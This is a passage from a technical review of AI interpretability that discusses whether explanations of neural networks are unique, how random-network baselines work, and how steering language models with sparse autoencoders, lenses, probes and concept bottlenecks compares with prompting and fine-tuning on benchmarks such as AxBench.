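*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats this as a problem of statistical inference. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many places without correcting for chance findings. Interpretability methods can likewise find an explanation in a network that has no relevant mechanism, but the paper argues that correcting for chance would often not be enough.

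In its framework, an explanation is an estimate, and a researcher has to specify three things before making it: which questions the explanation should answer, which explanations are candidates, and how to measure a wrong answer. For steering, the questions are combinations of inputs and edits. The error of a candidate *e* is its average error over these questions:

*L*(*e*) = average of *D*( the network's answer to *q*, the answer that *e* predicts )

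where *q* is a question and *D* measures the difference between two answers. The problem is *identifiable* if only one candidate has the lowest error. IIA fits this framework, with swaps as the questions.

The paper gives a minimal example of a problem that is not identifiable. A network copies its input *X* into two activations, *A* and *B*, and outputs 1 if either is 1. Each candidate explanation keeps some of these activations and sets the others to 0:

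| | *X* = 1, no edit | *X* = 0, no edit | *X* = 0, *A* set to 1 | *X* = 0, *B* set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| target network | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| keeps *A* only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| keeps *B* only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| keeps both | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| keeps neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without edits, three candidates fit perfectly. More data of the same kind would not distinguish them, because they agree on every input. Choosing the simplest would not help either, because it leaves a tie between keeping *A* and keeping *B* and rejects the only candidate that predicts both edits correctly.

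Adding edits is enough to tell the candidates apart here. More generally, if at least one candidate answers every question correctly, adding questions can reduce the number of perfect candidates but not increase it. In a large network, it is hard to know which edits to add, because a second path may matter only in certain contexts.

### Simpler maps and unfamiliar inputs

One reply to the triviality theorem is to allow only simple state maps, such as rotations. A rotation cannot assign an arbitrary output to every mixed code, so a high score is harder to get from the map alone. In the largest Pythia model, the rotation's score roughly followed the model's own progress on the task, as one would hope.

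Restricting the map to rotations may miss a variable that the network stores in a non-linear way. Researchers also have no agreed rule for how complicated a map may be. Sutter and colleagues say that researchers never resolved the same argument about *probes*, small models trained to read a property from a network's activations. Even rotations sometimes scored higher than the language model's own accuracy, which suggests that they too can supply part of the answer.

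Limiting the map is therefore a reasonable precaution against lookup tables, but it does not make an explanation unique. The searches in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* used no rotations or neural networks as maps and still found thousands of explanations.

Another reply is to test the map on inputs and edits that weren't used to find it. The theorem doesn't cover these, because its map is a table of known cases. Sutter and colleagues tried this on the task with names. When the test sentences used names absent from training, the non-linear map failed and the IIA was low.

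The new inputs have to differ from the earlier ones in a relevant way. The 100% scores for untrained models also came from held-out examples, but the names in those examples had already appeared in earlier ones. A random split of one collection of prompts can therefore miss the problem. The earlier tests of Alpaca with different price limits were more demanding.

This is the most useful reply for steering because it directly tests whether an edit will work where someone intends to use it, without having to settle how networks store information.

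### Comparing with an untrained network

A researcher can also apply the same method to networks with random weights and ask whether the trained network does better. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this into a test. With *B* random networks, the *p*-value, which is low when a result would be unusual for a random network, is

*p* = (1 + the number of random networks that score at least as high) / (*B* + 1)

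With 20 random networks, the lowest possible *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048. If all 20 get a perfect score, as the untrained Pythia models did with the non-linear map, *p* is 1 and the trained network's perfect score is no evidence for the explanation.

The paper tries this on probes of BERT. Probes on every layer predicted whether a film review was positive much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the same layer in 100 randomly reset versions of BERT. For parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only probes on the middle layers beat the random versions. Much of the information was already in the words, and even random layers passed it on.

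The result depends on what the researcher randomises. The paper's test on the locations of places kept Pythia's trained word representations and randomised only the later layers. Probes on the last of these random layers still explained about 38% of the variation in location. A researcher who compared the trained model with guessing would have credited that 38% to its later layers.

Scoring higher than a random network shows that training contributed to the score. It does not show that the proposed algorithm is the right one, because several rival algorithms could also pass. The comparison is easy to run and worth making, but it is more useful for ruling out bad explanations than for confirming good ones.

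### When different explanations are equivalent

One can also accept that several explanations fit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the explanations that the evidence allows, instead of picking one arbitrarily. In the two-path example, before any edits, this means reporting that either path is enough and that the evidence fits both.

Some of these explanations may differ only in wording. For example, one replacement model might have a variable for how full a tank is, and another for how empty it is. Setting the first to 30% is equivalent to setting the second to 70%, so the two models make the same predictions. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* mentions a deeper case from physics. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics start from different quantities but make identical experimental predictions.

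For steering, two replacement models are equivalent over a list of edits if they predict the same outcomes for all of them. Commutation guarantees this for any outcome that both models include. Let *R*₁ and *R*₂ be the replacement models, with intervention maps ω₁ and ω₂. If both squares commute for an edit *i*, and both models include the network's output *y*, then

*y* in *R*₁ under ω₁(*i*) = *y* in the target network under *i* = *y* in *R*₂ under ω₂(*i*)

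If each model's prediction is wrong by at most α, the two predictions differ by at most 2α. The equation doesn't cover edits outside the list, or variables that only one of the models has.

### Why control can survive a wrong explanation

The network with a backup path from the previous section shows what this means in practice. The backup adds to the output only when *h* is below 4. Compare two replacement models, one with the backup and one without:

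| Edit | Target network | Model without the backup | Model with the backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| *h* to 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| *h* to 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| *h* to 2 | 3.5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| *h* to 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

If every test so far has set *h* to 4 or more, both models fit the results perfectly. We can't tell from those results whether the network has a backup, because one model includes a backup and the other doesn't. Someone who only wants to raise *h* to 6 can safely use either model, but the choice matters if they lower *h* below 4.

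Non-uniqueness is therefore an immediate problem for explanation, but it becomes a problem for control only when someone makes edits beyond those tested. This supports the pragmatic view, which both *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* discuss, that an explanation can be good enough if it lets us predict and control what we need to.

But it is easy to leave the tested set without noticing. Each case includes both an edit and an input, so the same change to the same activation becomes a new case when a user types a new kind of prompt. The non-linear map for names failed in this way on an unfamiliar name, even though the edit itself was not strange.

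The pragmatic view also has less to offer if one tests every edit before using it, because a list of the results would then be as useful as the replacement model. The replacement model is most valuable for predicting the effects of edits that nobody has tried, which is where rival models can disagree. Testing a random sample of edits helps only within the declared set of edits.

Rival replacement models can help show where the predictions stop being reliable. One can look for an edit for which they predict different results, then try it in the target network. In the example above, setting *h* to 0 gives 3, which rules out the model without the backup. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests choosing questions this way, so that each answer removes as much uncertainty as possible. However, this requires a good rival. Nobody can list all the candidates for a large network, and two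 replacement models built by the same method may both leave out the same path.

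## Does steering through a replacement model work better than steering directly?

People can change what a language model does without a replacement model by prompting it, training it further, or pushing its activations in a direction found from examples. Using a replacement model takes more work than any of these, and so far it has not led to higher scores on steering benchmarks, where prompting usually scores best. The better argument for using one is that it may let people predict what an edit will do and find edits that they could not have specified with examples.

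### Three direct methods

*Prompting* means asking for the wanted behaviour in the model's input, for example by telling it to mention baseball in every answer. *Fine-tuning* means training the model further on examples of the behaviour. Some versions train fewer parameters and leave the original weights unchanged. LoRA trains a small set of added weights, and LoReFT trains a small edit to the activations.

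*Difference in means* steers with a direction found from labelled examples, as in the earlier edit that turned class B into class A. The direction is the model's average activations on texts that contain a concept minus its average activations on texts that don't. The method multiplies this direction by a steering strength and adds the result to the activations, which doesn't require knowing what the rest of the network does with them.

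### Encode, edit, decode

Interpretability methods describe activations in different terms, which makes them hard to compare. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, fitted four of them into one scheme:

*z* = *f*(*x*) (encode the activations as readable features)
*z*′ = *z* with one feature changed (edit)
*x*′ = *g*(*z*′) (decode the result back into activations)

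The network then continues from *x*′. The methods differ in their features and in how they decode:

| Method | What a feature stands for | How the edit returns to the network |
|---|---|---|
| sparse autoencoder | a learned direction, which somebody has to name | through the decoder |
| logit lens | one token of the vocabulary | through an approximate inverse of the lens |
| tuned lens | one token of the vocabulary | through an approximate inverse of the lens |
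| linear probe | one concept, learned from labelled examples | by adding the probe's direction to *x* |

A language model uses a table of weights at its last layer to turn activations into a score for every token. The *logit lens* applies that table to an earlier layer's activations to show which tokens already score highly. The *tuned lens* does the same, but applies a learned correction to the activations first. Neither came with a decoder, so Bhalla and colleagues built one for each.

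For the autoencoders and the lenses, an edit sets the chosen feature to α times the largest feature value, where α is the steering strength. If "beach" is 6, "museum" is 4 and "yoga" is 0, an edit with α = 1.5 sets "yoga" to 9, which makes it the strongest feature.

In the terms used earlier, the encoder is a state map and the decoder lifts the edit. The scheme has no rules for what happens after the edit, so its only prediction comes from the feature's name. For example, raising the "yoga" feature should make the model write about yoga.

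The *intervention success rate* measures how often this prediction comes true. For simple topics, it is the share of outputs that contain the intended word or phrase. The *coherence–intervention trade-off* compares that rate with the quality of the text. The language model Llama 3.1 rated each output for grammar, consistency and relevance to the prompt, and its ratings correlated well with human ratings.

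The tests used GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, with 210 open-ended prompts and ten topics, such as coffee, chess, snow and San Francisco. Of the four methods, the two lenses did best, succeeding about 50–60% of the time with text quality close to normal. Autoencoders and probes needed much larger edits to reach a reasonable success rate, and they reduced text quality more. Asking the model for the topic worked better than all four methods, except on GPT-2 Small, which can't follow instructions.

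The simple topics suited the lenses because each lens feature is a token, and an edit counted as a success if the matching word appeared. Bhalla and colleagues also tried three harder targets: religious speech, language about a particular gender, and answering in French. No editing method worked consistently on these. The logit lens could not be used for French at all because no short list of tokens stands for a whole language. Prompting again worked better than editing in most cases, especially for French.

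Two problems probably made the autoencoders less effective. Their feature labels were unreliable; for example, one feature labelled as references to coffee sometimes responded to beans. The experiment also replaced all the activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, so the network had already changed before anyone edited a feature. Clamping, as in the Golden Gate example, avoids the second problem because it keeps the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

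### AxBench

Ten topics are too few to settle the question. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested 500 concepts, taken from published labels of autoencoder features, at each of four layers, two in Gemma-2 2B and two in Gemma-2 9B. Methods that need examples got 144 per concept, half with the concept and half without.

Each steered model then answered ordinary instructions. A language model acting as judge gave every answer 0, 1 or 2 for each of three things: including the concept, following the instruction, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean, which punishes a single bad mark:

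score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Marks of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, and a 0 on any of the three makes the overall score 0, so an answer that just keeps repeating "baseball" scores 0. For each concept, Wu and colleagues chose the best steering strength on half of the instructions and scored the method on the other half.

| Method | Nine-billion model, layer 20 | Nine-billion model, layer 31 | Average over all four places |
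|---|---|---|---|
| prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.741 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.543 |
| difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 |
| sparse autoencoder | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 |
| linear probe | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.098 |

ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method, uses labelled examples to learn one direction that both detects a concept and produces it. Prompting worked much better on the larger model than on the smaller one, while the methods that edit activations along a single direction hardly improved or got worse.

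The benchmark also measured how well each method detects a concept in text, and this ranking was very different from the steering ranking. The linear probe was among the best at detection but among the worst at steering. Wu and colleagues also tried choosing each autoencoder feature by how well it detected the concept in the labelled examples. This raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. A feature that reliably responds to a concept may therefore do little to make the model produce it.

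### Choosing features by what they do

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) followed up this difference in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* by distinguishing *input features*, which respond to particular tokens in the text, from *output features*, which make the model produce particular tokens. In Gemma-2, input features are common in early layers, output features are common in late layers, and few features are both.

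To find output features, they apply the logit lens to a feature's direction and list its top 20 tokens. They then run the model on the neutral words "In my experience," with the feature turned up strongly. The *output score* is

*p*′ × (1 − *r*′/*V*) − *p* × (1 − *r*/*V*)

where *p* and *r* are the probability and rank of the highest-ranked token on the list before the edit, *p*′ and *r*′ are the same after it, and *V* is the size of the vocabulary. If the edit makes "hair" the likeliest next word with a probability of 0.8, up from nearly 0, the score is about 0.8.

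One early feature responds to the word "primary" and has an output score of almost 0. Amplifying it enough made the model repeat "school", as though "primary" had been the previous word. A late feature for hair has a score of 0.81, and amplifying it by the right amount made the model write a sensible sentence about a girl's hair.

Arad and colleagues then repeated the AxBench test on the nine-billion-parameter model, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1. The autoencoder scored 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31, roughly three times the original scores. At layer 31, it beat ReFT-r1 but not LoRA.

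Much of this gain was present before filtering. In Arad and colleagues' run, the unfiltered features already scored 0.293 at layer 20 and 0.387 at layer 31, perhaps because the instructions differed or the judge was inconsistent. Filtering raised those scores by 86% and 21%. Filtering also drops every concept whose feature fails the test, while the figures for the other methods cover AxBench's full list. The remaining concepts may be easier for any method. Even so, prompting scored about twice as high as the filtered features.

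Computing the output score is also a small experiment on the target network, since it means trying features out to find the useful ones. Planning in a replacement model should make such trials unnecessary.

### Results from 2026

More recent work on choosing features has improved the autoencoders' results further. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled features with the tags that people had put on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums. A feature that was active mainly in posts tagged "baseball" became the baseball feature. They kept up to 50 of the best matches per forum and chose a separate steering strength for each.

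On several forums, these features steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline, but that baseline used a different list of concepts, and popular forum tags may be easier targets. Prompting also improved with the new labels and still worked better than feature steering. Jørgensen and Hansen consider prompting an unfair comparison in one respect, because developers train these models to follow instructions. They regard feature steering as controlled damage to the model, more useful for testing whether a label is right than for running a product.

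Leaving out the output score made only a modest difference in the experiments. The selected features also steered better than random ones when both kept their old labels, so better labels do not fully explain the gain. But the method needs tagged text, and one supposed advantage of autoencoders was that they didn't need it.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) gives another reason why choosing features is difficult. An autoencoder may split one concept among several similar features, so choosing only those with the highest statistical scores leaves out others that steer about as well. Adding them can improve steering.

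Results have been less encouraging for harder targets such as reasoning. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) includes a small experiment that steered Gemma-3-12B with each of three features that seemed to represent reasoning. Accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 37.9% to between 13.6% and 33.3%. On competition mathematics, it stayed the same with one feature and fell with the other two.

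Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tried to correct a language model's medical mistakes. Of 400 short patient cases, 144 involved a hazard, and Qwen2.5-7B detected only 65 of them, even though a probe on its activations could tell hazardous cases from harmless ones almost perfectly. They found a direction by comparing the model's average activations on detected and missed hazards. Adding this direction at high strength corrected 19 of the 79 misses but made the model miss 4 of the 65 hazards it had detected before. At a tenth of that strength it corrected 5 misses, fewer than the 7 corrected by a random direction.

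Clamping autoencoder features changed none of the answers. This is weak evidence about autoencoders in general, because Basu and colleagues trained theirs on only these 400 cases, and it was far from sparse, with about 1,455 of its 16,384 features active at a time. The gap between how well the probe and the edits worked is more informative, because it shows that reading a fact from a network's activations isn't enough to know how to make the network act on it.

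### What the scores leave out

All these benchmarks measure whether the wanted behaviour appeared, but not whether a replacement model predicted it or predicted what else would change. They therefore test autoencoders as a source of steering directions and leave the planning step untested. The bridged edits in the four-layer network don't show whether steering through a replacement model works better, because Gao and colleagues did not compare them with prompting or with a direction from labelled examples.

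Two edits with the same score can also be quite different. Bhalla and colleagues found that the autoencoder's edits were almost at right angles to those of the lenses, even when both succeeded. In effect, the methods lifted the same intended change into the network in different ways. The edits may therefore have different side effects, which a success rate doesn't measure.

To test the replacement model more fairly, researchers would record its prediction before each edit, including which answers should stay the same, and then count how many predictions came true. They would also need to compare the results with a simple baseline, such as predicting that the model will talk about whatever the feature's label says, which is often right and takes no planning.

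Researchers began to forecast the effects of steering in 2026, though mostly with statistics instead of a replacement model:

- Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, predict how hard one must push a feature from the directions of its neighbours in the autoencoder, before running the model at all. The correlation reached at most 0.55 in size. On Qwen3-8B the method could only tell which features would respond, and in both models it was weaker in deep layers.
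- *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) finds that simple statistics about a feature help predict its side effects in four models. In new contexts, features that looked clean did steer more cleanly by some measure, but the useful statistics differed from model to model. Most tests used only one strength.
- *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) separates how much another behaviour will change from which way. The size depends mostly on the behaviour that changes, while the direction also depends on the behaviour being steered, and is harder to forecast.

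These results show that some prediction is possible before intervening. They also set a standard for replacement models, which take far more resources to build than a few statistics and so should predict side effects better.

### Removing a cue that nobody had labelled

The best evidence for planning with readable features comes from a task where the direct methods lack the examples they need. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024), a classifier labeled each short biography as a professor's or a nurse's. Gender predicted profession perfectly in the training data, so training did not favor one cue over the other, and the classifier mostly learned gender.

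Difference in means would not help here, because the difference between the average professor and the average nurse in these data includes both profession and gender. To separate them, someone would need examples that break the correlation between the two, or would at least need to suspect that gender is the problem and collect examples of it.

Marks and colleagues used sparse autoencoders on the small language model Pythia-70M, whose activations the classifier reads. They estimated the effect of deleting a feature as

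estimated effect = slope × (0 − the feature's value)

where the slope says how much the output changes when the feature rises slightly. If the slope is 0.5 and the value is 4, deleting the feature should lower the output by 2. One can calculate the slopes for all features together, without deleting any of them. The estimates agreed well with the actual effects, except in the earliest layers, where they were too small. Averaging the slope over ten points between 0 and the feature's value made them much more accurate.

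A person then looked at the influential features, judged which had nothing to do with the profession, and deleted those. Marks and colleagues call this SHIFT. They tested the result on balanced data, where gender is no guide to profession. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and "worst group" is the lowest accuracy among male and female professors and nurses:

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
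|---|---|---|---|
| original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| neurons deleted, chosen with balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| features deleted, chosen with balanced data | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| features deleted by human judgement (SHIFT) | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

A gender accuracy of 50 means the classifier's answers no longer depend on gender. With retraining, SHIFT almost matched a classifier trained on balanced data. The features the person chose also worked better for the worst group than features chosen automatically with access to the balanced data. The person deleted each feature for a reason others could check, such as that it responds to "she" and "her".

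*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated the task with autoencoders specialised for the subject and improved the edit further. It chose the features automatically, so the result is evidence that better features help, but not that human judgement does.

This success has clear limits. The model was tiny, the classifier had two possible answers, and gender is easy to recognise in a list of texts. Deleting features is also a milder edit than pushing one to many times its usual value. The slopes are only a linear approximation of the network, so they would miss a backup path that becomes active after a deletion.

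### Networks built for editing

One can build readable variables into a network instead of finding a readable model of an existing one. A *concept bottleneck model* first predicts a set of named concepts, then predicts the answer from those concepts alone. For example, a bird classifier might predict wing colour and beak shape, then use only those to name the species. If it predicts the wrong beak shape, a person can correct it and the answer updates. No lifting is necessary, because the concept is already a variable in the network and the answer depends only on the concepts.

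But somebody has to label the concepts in the training data, and the list may leave out something the task needs. Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, wanted similar corrections in ordinary networks. They train a probe to read the concepts from the activations *z*, using a small labelled set. To correct a concept, they look for new activations *z*′ that minimise

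λ × (mismatch between the probe's reading of *z*′ and the corrected concepts) + distance from *z* to *z*′

and let the network continue from *z*′. This is a rule for choosing among lifts. It takes the nearest one, and λ sets how closely the probe's reading has to match.

The nearest lift is not always the most natural. In the earlier two-path network, *h*₁ is 4 and *h*₂ is 8, and setting *S* to 9 means finding values with 0.5*h*₁ + 0.25*h*₂ = 9. The nearest solution sets both to 12. This gives the right output, but on every ordinary input *h*₂ is twice *h*₁.

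Laguna and colleagues define *intervenability* as the average drop in the network's error when someone corrects its concepts:

intervenability = average of (error without the edit − error after the edit)

They then fine-tune the later part of the network so that correcting concepts helps more. On chest X-rays, where the concepts were findings such as fractures, corrections helped only after fine-tuning, and the network then outperformed a concept bottleneck model. Even without corrections, its accuracy at spotting abnormal X-rays was 0.808, compared with 0.789 before fine-tuning and 0.765 for the bottleneck model, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. In tests on artificial data, fine-tuning still worked with 0.5% of the original labelled data. For ordinary photographs, other AI models supplied the concept labels.

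The drawback is that the target network changes, as it does in interchange intervention training. Intervenability also increases as answers improve, so a high value doesn't show that anyone could predict what a wrong or unusual correction would do.

Readable variables do not guarantee control in a large language model either. Basu and colleagues also tested Steerling-8B, which sends its computation through a layer of 33,732 named concepts. At the best setting, changing the concepts linked to hazards corrected 17 of the model's 85 missed hazards but made it miss 25 of the 47 it had detected. Suppressing random concepts corrected 26 misses and caused 29 new ones. Steering with the hazard concepts therefore worked no better than suppressing random ones, though this is one model and one task.

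Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, concludes that one readable layer is not enough and proposes a model that passes through several checkpoints before each output. Each checkpoint has a meaning that people can read and a value they can change. For example, an automated customer-service agent might have to state a refund amount at a checkpoint, where someone could lower it before the agent pays. The steps between checkpoints can remain opaque, so the model keeps most of the flexibility of a neural network.

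Yang also objects that autoencoders and cross-layer transcoders are too large to run alongside a deployed model. Their size matters for continuous monitoring but less for steering, because a planned edit may be just a fixed list of numbers to add to the activations.

The proposal has no experiments, so nobody knows what such a model would cost or how capable it would be. According to Yang, the main obstacles are building a set of symbols that covers as many subjects as a language model does, connecting it to the neural parts, and deciding which knowledge belongs in the symbols and which in the neural parts. The definition requires later steps to depend on each checkpoint but lets them use other information too. An opaque step that can still read the customer's original request may therefore work out the old refund amount again after someone has changed it.
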